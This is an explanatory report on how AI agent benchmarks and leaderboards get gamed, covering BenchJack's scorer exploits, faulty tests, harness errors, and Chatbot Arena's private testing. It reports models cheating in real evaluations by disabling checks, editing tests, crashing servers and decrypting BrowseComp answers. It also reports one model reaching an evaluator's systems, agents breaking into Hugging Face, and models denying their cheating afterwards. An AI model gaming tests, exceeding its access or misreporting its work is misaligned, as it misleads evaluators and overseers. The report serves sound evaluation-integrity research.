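### How SWE-bench came to accept false results

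SWE-bench is a coding benchmark made from problems that people reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The agent reads a report and submits a patch, a set of changes to the project's code. The harness applies the patch inside a container, an environment with its own files and programs. It then runs the project's tests there and reads which ones passed.

The SWE-bench harness restores the known test files before running them, so an agent cannot cheat by rewriting those tests. But the harness leaves other new files in place, and the testing software automatically loads certain configuration files. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, showed that a patch containing one short configuration file could make the testing software report every test as passed. The same patch worked on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people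 had checked for quality.

The harness read a report from an environment that the agent's patch could change. Better tests would not have helped, because the harness never received their real results.

### Eight kinds of flaw

Wang and colleagues, a team at UC Berkeley, examined reported cases of reward hacking in agent benchmarks and sorted the causes into eight classes.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
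|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scorer share files, a container or a running program | SkillsBench tests the work in the same container where the agent had administrator rights |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | NetArena published 5,000 answers along with its code |
| Code execution in the scorer | The scorer runs text from the agent as code | AgentBench did this with some answers to database tasks |
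| Judge prompt injection | The agent's answer enters the judge's prompt without protection | WebArena put no boundary between the judge's instructions and the answer |
| Weak string matching | The scorer accepts any answer that contains the right words | On some WebArena tasks, a long list of possible answers passed |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scorer gives credit without a proper check | Terminal-Bench counted a run with no test results as a pass |
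| Trust in untrusted output | The scorer accepts a result that the agent could have written | FrontierSWE read the score from a file the agent could edit |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require | AgentBench gave its database environment control over the host's containers |

The classes overlap. The paper lists the SWE-bench flaw as an isolation failure in one place and as trust in untrusted output in another, and both descriptions fit. Excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark on their own, but they make the other flaws more damaging.

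The team also turned the classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, which has 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers, such as whether the evaluation code runs outside the agent's container and whether crashed tasks still count towards the total. One check that takes almost no effort is to give every task to an agent that returns an empty response and investigate any task on which it scores above zero.

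### What BenchJack did to ten benchmarks

BenchJack, which the same paper introduces, has a coding agent carry out the audit. In the experiments, that agent was Claude Code. The audit has three main stages:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The agent sets up the benchmark, finds the scoring code and maps every point at which material from an evaluated model reaches the scorer.
2. **Flaw scan.** It checks the code for all eight classes, with help from ordinary code-scanning tools, and records the location, severity and affected tasks for each flaw.
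3. **Exploit construction.** It writes a program that tries to get the highest score without doing the tasks, runs it and improves it.

The exploit must go through the benchmark's official evaluation program, use only the information and actions available to an evaluated model, and leave the benchmark's code unchanged until the run starts. This last stage, running the exploit, gives much stronger evidence than a code review. A suspicious line of code may turn out to be harmless, but a perfect score for no work leaves little doubt that the benchmark can be exploited.

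Wang and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten benchmarks, covering areas such as coding, web browsing and desktop use. They report that it found 219 flaws and that its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a task. The lowest of those nine scores was on SkillsBench, where the exploit passed 79 of 88 tasks. On the tenth benchmark, AgentBench, it passed 300 of 903.

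The exploits are more informative than the number of flaws. Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, so a benchmark with fifty flaws in fifty separate tasks may be harder to cheat on than one with a single flaw in its shared container. The 219 flaws are also less certain than the exploits, because the coding agent both found them and rated their severity, and running an exploit confirms only the flaws it uses.

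Two of the exploits seem to stretch the audit's rules. On WebArena, the program standing in for the evaluated model also answered the calls meant for the judge and marked its own answers correct. A model under evaluation couldn't normally answer those calls, so the reported score of 812 out of 812 may be too high. On MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, the exploit downloaded public data that contained the answers, although BenchJack's instructions forbade cheating by downloading files. But MLE-bench gives its agents internet access, so a real agent could do the same.

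These results are separate from the same team's earlier audit of eight benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported in April that an exploit agent had scored 100%, or very close to it, on six of them. It scored about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer. The paper from May leaves out GAIA and reports an exploit that worked on all 369 OSWorld tasks. Because the two audits overlap, the total number of broken benchmarks is less than 18.

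### Patching the benchmarks

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent patch each benchmark against the exploit and the related flaws. Almost all of the original exploits failed when rerun on the patched benchmarks, but BenchJack found a new exploit for every benchmark. The table shows the share of tasks that an exploit passed before the patches and the share that a new exploit passed after one round of patches.

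| Benchmark | Before patches | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |

A designer who tested the patches only against the known exploits would have concluded that nearly every benchmark was safe. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the patched harness rejected any submission that touched a configuration file listed as dangerous. The new exploit put its code in an ordinary part of the project that the tests load, and passed 400 of the 500 tasks.

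The AgentBench result shows that an audit can also miss vulnerabilities the first time. The original exploit passed only database tasks, while the new one passed 135 operating-system tasks. Those tasks were presumably vulnerable from the start, so the original figure of 33% was too low.

The team repeated the patching and attacking on the four benchmarks where the first round had cut the rate by more than half: WebArena, OSWorld, SWE-bench Pro and AgentBench. Within three rounds, BenchJack could no longer exploit WebArena or OSWorld, and the rate on the other two was below 10%. The team did not run these extra rounds on SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. Wang and colleagues argue that such benchmarks need a new design. This is plausible given how easily BenchJack got around the patches, but the experiment shows only that one round of patching was not enough.

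A rate of 0% means this auditor found no further exploit, but a stronger auditor might find one. A patch can also lower the rate by making the benchmark worse. One OSWorld patch assigns a score of zero to any task whose expected answer comes from the machine the agent controls. This prevents agents from cheating on those tasks but also makes the tasks impossible to pass.

On MLE-bench, the new exploit failed on only one task. A patch had changed the gold-medal rule so that scores had to exceed the threshold, not just reach it. On this task the threshold was already the maximum score, so even an honest agent with a perfect answer would have missed the gold medal. Anyone who patches a benchmark should therefore retest it with known correct solutions as well as new attacks.

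### Why isolation matters more than patches

Across the ten benchmarks, the best predictor of whether the patches held was whether the data the scorer reads come from a different user account, process or container than the agent's.

Terminal-Bench gave the agent administrator rights in the same container where the tests later ran. One patch placed the test results between secret random markers to stop an agent from inserting fake results elsewhere in the output. A later exploit replaced a system program that runs the tests, so the fake results appeared between the genuine markers.

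SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult successor to SWE-bench Verified, ended up with much stronger protection. Patches to the benchmark moved the program that interprets the test results out of the container, made the working files read-only and cut off the network. The new exploit still passed 171 of the 731 tasks. All 171 were among the 266 Python tasks, of which it passed 64%. The program that interprets the results still read text that the tests printed inside the container, and the agent's patch could influence that text.

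Coding benchmarks are especially hard to secure because the work being tested is itself code. An evaluator can copy the agent's patch into a fresh container, which leaves behind any system programs the agent replaced. But the patch still has to run there, and it may contain the exploit. A safer scorer runs the agent's code in one process, checks its results in another, and passes only simple data between them. The revised version of one SkillsBench task worked roughly like this and kept the expected results where the agent could not access them, and the new exploit failed on it.

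Isolating the scorer does not help when the answers are already public. The MLE-bench patches removed the private answers from the agent's container, but most of the test questions kept their identification numbers from the original competition data. An agent with internet access could use these numbers to look up the answers. To prevent this, the designers would have to use new data, disguise the old data thoroughly or restrict network access. Blocking all access would be awkward because many agents need the network to reach the model that controls them.

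Designers can separate the tested agent from the scoring process from the start. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents try to improve published scientific methods. The agent cannot access the final test data, and a separate evaluation agent computes the score with a standard program instead of the first agent's code. A third agent inspects every run for cheating. The designers added these protections after pilot runs exposed shortcuts.

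### Why the audits rated judge injection as minor

Wang and colleagues rate prompt injection of judges near the bottom of their severity scale and code execution in the scorer at the top. The low rating for prompt injection seems to conflict with the laboratory experiments, in which combined injection techniques succeeded in at least 90% of pointwise tests on translation.

The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference. The ten benchmarks mostly scored answers by fixed rules. Only WebArena used a model judge, and only for certain kinds of answer, so the audit had few chances to find attacks on judges. An audit of chatbot benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, where a judge decides every result, would probably have rated injection as much more serious.

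In an audit, a flaw's severity also depends on how much of the benchmark it affects, which the success rate of attacks on a judge does not measure. Suppose an injection fools a judge 90% of the time, but the judge scores only a tenth of the tasks. The injection can raise the total score by at most 9 percentage points, while a flaw in a shared container might raise it by 100. If the judge scored every task, the injection could add up to 90 points, and the two flaws would be almost equally serious.

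The audit also provides little evidence about how well WebArena's judge resists injection. The exploit supplied the judge's verdicts, so it didn't need a working injection. For most other tasks, it could read the answers from a file, which was easier than manipulating a judge. According to the paper, a single biased verdict decides the whole task, which makes the flaw sound more serious than the paper's severity rating suggests.

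The same uncertainty applies to the patched version, which limits the length of an answer, marks where it begins and ends, and requires the verdict in a fixed form. In Li and colleagues' experiments, marking where an answer begins and ends barely reduced the average attack success rate. That BenchJack failed to exploit WebArena after three rounds is therefore weak evidence that WebArena's judge is safe from someone who specialises in attacking judges.

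Wang and colleagues recommend fixed scoring rules wherever possible, because a scorer without a model judge isn't vulnerable to prompt injection. Their checklist also includes comparing a judge's scores with rule-based checks. Neither measure helps much with essays and other open-ended answers, which fixed rules score badly.

### Tests that are wrong even when nobody cheats

An exploitable flaw changes an agent's score only if the agent exploits it, while a wrong test can raise or lower the scores of honest agents too. Several audits concentrate on wrong tests, and others look for both problems.

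*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is based on the researchers' own experience, good practice in existing benchmarks, known failures and advice on particular evaluation methods. The checklist covers whether the task and its environment are sound, whether a pass means that the agent completed the task, and whether the benchmark's designers report its limitations. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers on the project manually inspected benchmarks and found that they overestimated performance by up to 100%.

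In the talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, Kang (2025) gives an example from TAU-bench, which tests customer-service agents. When a user asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, a good agent checks the rules and refuses, but an agent that does nothing also passes. Kang reports that the do-nothing agent outscored one of OpenAI's reasoning models, although the talk's transcript and summary name different models. The Agent-Eval Checklist recommends running an agent that gives empty responses, which would have revealed the problem.

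Kang also says that correcting errors in SWE-bench Verified would change about 24% of the positions on its leaderboard. KernelBench tests programs written for graphics processors, and 31% of the programs by the company Sakana AI that it marked as correct were wrong.

A blog post about the checklist, ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, gives an example of each type of flaw. SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, stored its test files where an agent could overwrite them to make itself pass. Fixing this flaw can only lower scores. In another benchmark, the scorer checked for part of a web page that the website had since removed, so agents that did the task correctly still failed, and a fix can only raise scores.

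The team used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which measures how well agents can attack vulnerable software. ddkang's *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that two major fixes lowered agents' success rates by closing off ways to cheat. In a test of dangerous capabilities, an inflated score could make a model seem more dangerous than it is.

Language models can also look for faulty tests. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and environment settings, and asked them to find contradictions. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, the instructions named one data file while the reference solution used another. In a second, the instructions asked for drugs in a chemical notation but the scoring script looked for their ordinary names, so an agent that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

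The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 such defects, although annotators and subject experts had reviewed the tasks several times. On 50 bioinformatics tasks from another benchmark, five models together found 20 of the 24 problems that experts had identified, for less than $15 in total, which is far less than expert review costs. This result doesn't show how many of the models' warnings were correct, so a person still has to check each one. The expert review came from Phylo, a company that employs some of the researchers, though they say the review was independent of their software.

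### Errors in the harness

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Berriche, Shalby and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions. They treat a benchmark as a chain of steps:

*S* = *A*(*E*(*I*(*m*, *P*(*D*))))

*D* is the dataset, *P* turns it into prompts, *I* runs the model *m*, *E* extracts and scores the answers, and *A* combines the results into the score *S*. An error at any step can change the score.

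One benchmark stopped each response at the first line break. Qwen3.6, a reasoning model, often produced a line break before answering, so the harness recorded an empty response. Letting the model finish and removing its reasoning before extracting the answer raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.

The paper identifies 15 kinds of failure. One of the most extreme cases involved the method of extracting answers from responses, which affected eight of the ten models tested. The largest difference was 79.7 points, but the median among those eight was 1.3.

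When Berriche and colleagues ran all eight benchmarks with consistent settings, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. Typical rankings may have been more stable than this suggests, because each model had eight chances to move that far. Still, these shifts mean that someone who can choose the harness settings may be able to choose which model wins, much as Messing found for Terminal-Bench.

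Their harness uses a language model to extract and judge answers, because fixed rules alone can reject correct answers over their format. This makes sense when the evaluated models don't try to manipulate the evaluation, but it brings back the weakness that Wang and colleagues wanted to remove. An evaluator who expects manipulation might require a stricter format instead, as long as the instructions state it clearly and the report counts badly formatted answers separately from wrong ones.

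### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench has both types of flaw. In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

OpenAI audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit deliberately covered difficult tasks, but it means that at least about 16% of all tasks had faulty tests. The best score left only 19% of tasks unsolved, so faulty tests may account for much of the apparent room for improvement. The audit also found contamination, which could raise scores while faulty tests lower them.

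OpenAI's audit found that the tests rejected correct solutions, which lowers honest scores. Wang and colleagues cite the audit as evidence of a different problem, that the tests could pass incorrect solutions. Other research that Kang describes did find that problem.

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken as well. Yet it was one of the benchmarks on which BenchJack's patches worked best. A benchmark needs one audit for bad tests and another for ways an agent can tamper with the scorer, such as submitting a patch that makes the testing software report a pass, because fixing one problem doesn't fix the other.

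### How often agents use the flaws

An audit can't show how much published scores have risen because of an exploitable flaw. Suppose a model honestly solves a share *a* of the tasks. On the rest, it tries an exploit a share *h* of the time, and the exploit works on a share *e* of those attempts. The reported score is

*S* = *a* + (1 − *a*) · *h* · *e*

BenchJack estimates *e*, how often an exploit works when tried. If a model's score without the exploit, *a*, is 60% and the exploit always works, the score stays at 60% if the model never tries it, rises to 62% if the model tries it on 5% of the tasks it would otherwise fail, and rises to 80% if it tries it on half of them. All three scores are consistent with a BenchJack result of 100%.

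Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show frontier models using these exploits in normal evaluations, and that models might find some of them hard to create. A coding agent did build all ten, but it was told to cheat and could study the benchmark's source code. An agent under evaluation usually has a task to complete and may never see the scorer. Developers and outside evaluators have caught models exploiting similar flaws, so *h* is sometimes above zero, but estimating it for a particular benchmark requires records of what agents did in real runs.

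## What happened on public leaderboards and in real evaluation runs

In 2025, CAISI searched old transcripts of its own agent evaluations for cheating. A transcript is the full record of a run, including what the model wrote, which tools it called and what the tools returned. CAISI had collected these for other purposes, so they show what models did on ordinary tasks when nobody had told them to cheat.

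CAISI's *Background* explains that a solution counts as cheating when it goes against the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no written rule. This makes sense for measurement, because the score is wrong whether or not the model was told the rule.

In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three different language models read each transcript. They received the rubric of known tricks, the original score, and information about the intended solution, such as the official fix for a bug. Each rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept cases that averaged at least 5. People then checked every successful case in the published counts, so few of these are likely to be false alarms.

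NIST reports how many transcripts contained a pass that the model got by cheating:

| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

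These averages combine models with very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, five models each tried 498 tasks once. CAISI found that o4-mini produced all five passes in the third row, which is 1% of its runs, and o3 produced both cases in the second row. The reviewers found neither kind of pass for GPT-5, Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528. Even an error of one percentage point can change the order of two models with similar scores.

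The 4.8% on CVE-Bench may also matter more than it seems, because it is a share of all transcripts, not just of passes. If the models passed 20% of their runs, for example, almost a quarter of those passes would be false. Several models found the same loopholes in a few of the 15 tasks.

Failed attempts were much more common. In Cybench, a model has to find a secret string called a flag in each of 40 hacking challenges. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a flag at least once, and some guessed in most of their attempts, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini edited the test files in eight tasks, but the edits had no effect because the harness restored the files before scoring.

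One of o3's failed attempts resembled BenchJack's exploit for the same benchmark. The model added a configuration file that loads automatically, to try to make the tests run on a newer version of the code. So at least one model tried this kind of exploit without any instruction to cheat, although it didn't find one that worked.

### Cheating attempts by newer models

Most of the models in CAISI's review are now old. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a similar analysis of newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview. AISI used a language model to search transcripts of cybersecurity tasks for actions that were out of scope or against the rules. Every model tested tried to cheat in some runs.

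AISI tested five models, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs for each. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which would be 67 runs. This rate isn't directly comparable with CAISI's 4.8% on CVE-Bench, because AISI counted attempts and CAISI counted successes. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. As far as they know, no successful cheating has inflated those results.

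Stronger models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. AISI suggests that how a developer trains a model has a large effect on cheating, which would mean that an evaluator can't predict how much a model will cheat from its general ability.

The most serious case in AISI's analysis began when an evaluator misconfigured a task so that no model could solve it. The model being tested kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes the break-in as an attempt to cheat.

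A record of a model's actions is better evidence of what happened than the model's own account. When asked afterwards, the models AISI tested didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

### Two published scores that developers corrected

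IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model from 2026, first appeared with a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified, higher than the best score in OpenAI's account of the benchmark that February (80.9%). Its developer, IQuestLab, then reran the evaluation in the official environment and published a score of 76.2%.

According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the original run used outdated containers that still held each project's later history, where the model could look for the change that fixed the bug. The 5.2-point correction equals 26 of the 500 tasks, but scores also vary from run to run, so the leak may not explain all of it. Both the original and corrected scores come from the developer. Using old containers looks more like carelessness than deception, but it is hard to say more without the transcripts.

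To prevent this, Epoch AI deletes all project history after the date of the original bug report and blocks network access when it runs the benchmark. The SWE-bench project also publishes logs of leaderboard submissions, so when users discovered the loophole, they could check how much it had affected earlier results.

The other correction concerned BrowseComp, a benchmark of how well models find information on the web. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes how the model worked out that it was taking a test, identified the test as BrowseComp and decrypted the answers.

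Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that a better detection system found three unintended solutions that the original system had missed in the best single-agent run. Anthropic marked all three wrong, which lowered the score only slightly, from 83.97% to 83.73%. These figures cover every kind of unintended solution, including answers that had leaked onto the web, so they don't show how often the model decrypted anything.

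Anthropic treated the multi-agent version differently. The new system flagged 11 solutions there, and Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The model still got eight of the 11 right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score almost four times as much. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still got five of 11 flagged questions right after the same treatment. A model that cheats on a question may therefore have been able to answer it without cheating, so marking the answer wrong can make the score too low.

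### How the treatment of cheating changes a score

The choice of how to count cheating made little difference on BrowseComp because it affected so few answers. But when METR, a non-profit evaluator, measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on that choice.

A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. A simplified version of the curve is

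*p* = 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*)

where *t* is the length of a task, *h* is the horizon and *p* is the chance of success. Rearranging gives *h* = *t* · *p*/(1 − *p*).

Suppose a model tries ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two.

| Treatment of the four cheats | Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 4 of 10 (40%) | 10.7 hours |
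| Leave them out | 4 of 6 (67%) | 32 hours |
| Count them as successes | 8 of 10 (80%) | 64 hours |

The success rate doubles from top to bottom, but the horizon grows sixfold. METR's real calculation uses many tasks and a more flexible curve, but the horizon also grows much faster than the success rate when a model cheats often on the longest tasks. In May, METR had also warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the figures of 71 and 270 hours are far above that limit.

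None of the three treatments is right for every purpose. Counting cheats as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which the BrowseComp reruns suggest is often false. Leaving them out is fair only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't have solved. Counting them as successes measures how often the model gets a passing score, honestly or not. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks is better, but rerunning many long tasks is expensive, and the model may find new loopholes. When a rerun isn't possible, publishing all three figures at least prevents anyone from reporting only the most convenient one.

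GPT-6 Astra also has two very different scores on the same benchmark, but the difference came from the test harness, not from cheating. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of interactive tasks. Astra got the lower score with the Standard harness, which treats models from every company the same way. It got the higher score with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing the information a model keeps available during a long task.

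The two scores differ in protocol, meaning the conditions under which the model took the test. The foundation ran both versions, labelled the scores and published them on the same day. Astra didn't get the answers in advance or interfere with the scoring. The Standard score can be used to compare Astra with other models, while the other score shows what Astra can do with software built for it. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with a rival's score on the Standard harness would be misleading, but that would be the fault of whoever made the comparison.

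### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented problem on public leaderboards is selective reporting. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. The site had published most of this data. The researchers also collected 5,800 matches from the site and recorded how anonymous models identified themselves, to count the unreleased models each company was testing.

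*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports finding 27 private variants from Meta on Chatbot Arena in March 2025, shortly before the release of Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for images. It also reports ten from Google over three months and none from academic laboratories. A developer could test all its variants, see the scores and publish only the one it preferred. This raises the published score even when all the variants are equally good, as the calculation for the best of *K* variants showed.

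Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained this way. They tested the effect with their own models instead. They entered Aya-Vision-8B twice under different names, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclose this and explain that they began the study after noticing that Arena showed users one of Cohere's models less often than its competitors' models.

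A second problem was that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a different model from the one people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the site's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of its matches and promised to add the publicly released version. A rule against hiding scores wouldn't have prevented this problem, because the published score was genuine.

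### What the operators disputed

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* accepts some of the recommendations and rejects several of the claims. LMArena points out that the margins of error for the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B overlap, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is right, but it doesn't contradict the study's argument, because ordinary noise is the reason a developer gains from entering twice and hiding the lower score.

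The main disagreement is over how much testing several variants raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper puts it at about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on how much the simulated variants differed in quality, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 Elo points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

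A rough calculation supports the smaller number. Under the Elo formula, the rating of a model that faces equally strong opponents, with no ties, has a standard error of about 347/√*n* points after *n* votes. With 3,000 votes, this is 6.3 points. The highest rating among 50 equally good variants is, on average, about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 points. Messing's projection of 10 points for 27 variants and 3,464 votes is similar.

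The gain is larger when there are fewer votes. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best score among 27 variants would be about 22 points too high. That is slightly more than the gap between the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which was enough for the higher-scoring copy to pass four models. LMArena argues that private testing is good because it helps companies find their best model. That is reasonable, as long as the published score comes from new votes.

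LMArena also denies that it favoured large companies. It says its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025. But it promised to state explicitly in a future policy that every developer may test several variants, which suggests the earlier policy did not make this clear.

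### Unequal access to the votes and questions

Private testing also gives developers data, because a company that runs its model on its own servers receives every question that users ask the model in matches. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. A single model from one of these two companies took part in up to 34% of a day's matches, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

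LMArena rejected a figure of 8.8% for open models' share and said the true share was 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from which models are counted, because the lower figure covers only fully open-source models. When Singh and colleagues add models whose parameters are public, the total is 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

To test whether Arena data are useful for training, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, replacing 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples with data from Arena. The win rate against Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. MMLU scores fell slightly, from 66.5% to 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

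LMArena objects that a model judged the answers on Arena-Hard, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters. Singh and colleagues had already pointed out that rankings on Arena-Hard have a 98.6% correlation with those on Arena. But that correlation is for models in general, and a model trained on Arena data might please the judge more than it pleases people. The training could also have made the model better at chat questions everywhere, which MMLU's multiple-choice questions wouldn't reveal. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data help with similar questions, but a doubled win rate on Arena-Hard is weak evidence of how large any gain would be on Arena itself.

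Old questions are more valuable because users repeat them. In the data Cohere received, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in matches, although LMArena had officially retired only 47. This can distort the ranking because a retired model keeps its old results while the questions change. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the final order of the others. The simulated models had very different strengths on the two tasks, so the effect on the real leaderboard may well be smaller.

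### Arena's rules since the dispute

The site now calls itself Arena. The table compares the study's five recommendations with the policy that Arena last updated on April 30, 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives scores of unreleased models only to the developer, who may withdraw a model during testing |
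| Limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, with no limit except Arena's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Choose matches to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models usually have equal chances, but new and leading models may appear more often |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

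Arena has adopted the recommendation about retired models in full but has kept private testing. It does prevent retraction for public models. Once a public model's test begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score.

Arena's main response to selective reporting is to mark a model's score as preliminary if the developer tested the model privately before release. The label stays until the model has received enough new votes. In 2025, LMArena planned to require 2,000 new votes, but only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The 2026 policy improves on this by dropping the ten-model condition, but it doesn't specify the number of votes.

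How well this works depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. Suppose the best of 27 variants is 22 points too high after 1,000 votes. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes to the old ones, the error falls to about 7 points. If it uses only the new votes, the expected error is zero. The policy doesn't specify which method Arena uses, and readers can't correct the score themselves because Arena doesn't publish the number of variants.

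The policy also addresses what happened with Llama 4. When a model appears on Arena before its general release, the developer must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. Arena removes the entry if they turn out to differ.

Unequal access to data is likely to continue. Arena shares conversations from private tests with the developers who run them, so a company that tests more variants receives more data. Arena reweights the votes so that showing some models more often doesn't bias the scores, but this doesn't give other developers access to those conversations.

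### Cases that nobody counted

Each of these records is missing some cases, and it is often unclear how many runs the known cases came from.

Anthropic's corrections show that a search can easily miss cases. Its improved system found three more for Opus 4.6 and nine more for Sonnet 4.6 in runs that an earlier search had already covered. Anthropic rechecked only the best single-agent configuration of each model, so other configurations may contain more.

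AISI estimated how much its monitor misses by testing it on cheating that people had already found. If the monitor caught 80% of those examples, the 67 runs it flagged for GPT-5.4 would be corrected to about 84. But people usually find the obvious cases, and a monitor probably does worse on subtle ones, so even the corrected figure could be too low.

A behavior that never appears in *n* independent runs could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. CAISI found no cases of GPT-5 looking up newer code in 498 runs on SWE-bench Verified, which is compatible with a rate of up to 0.6%. If the reviewers miss half of such cases, the limit doubles to 1.2%.

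The missing denominator is a bigger problem for single incidents. The Hugging Face break-in and the decrypted BrowseComp answers prove that a model can do these things during a real evaluation. But a database of incidents doesn't include the uneventful runs, so nobody can work out a rate from it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* avoids this by starting with 8,600 transcripts of real coding work and looking for bad behaviour in them. That gives a denominator for everyday use, but a model may behave differently when it is taking a test.

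None of these cases involved an answer written to fool a judge. Such attacks may be rare in real evaluations, but their absence here may also reflect where people looked, since CAISI and AISI studied agents on tasks that mostly have fixed scoring rules.

### Transcript review and stricter test conditions

CAISI now recommends routine transcript review, and its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains how to make it more reliable. It helps to start with reviewers that flag too much, such as every internet search, and then refine the rubric by reading what they flag. Telling reviewers the intended solution also made them much better at recognising unintended ones. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a later paper, written with AISI and other evaluators, that covers the whole process, including how to check the reviewers.

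Reviewing transcripts can also reveal errors that make scores too low. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports runs in which the model refused the task or its tools didn't work. A low score from such a run is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested. This matters most when the evaluator wants to know whether a model is dangerous.

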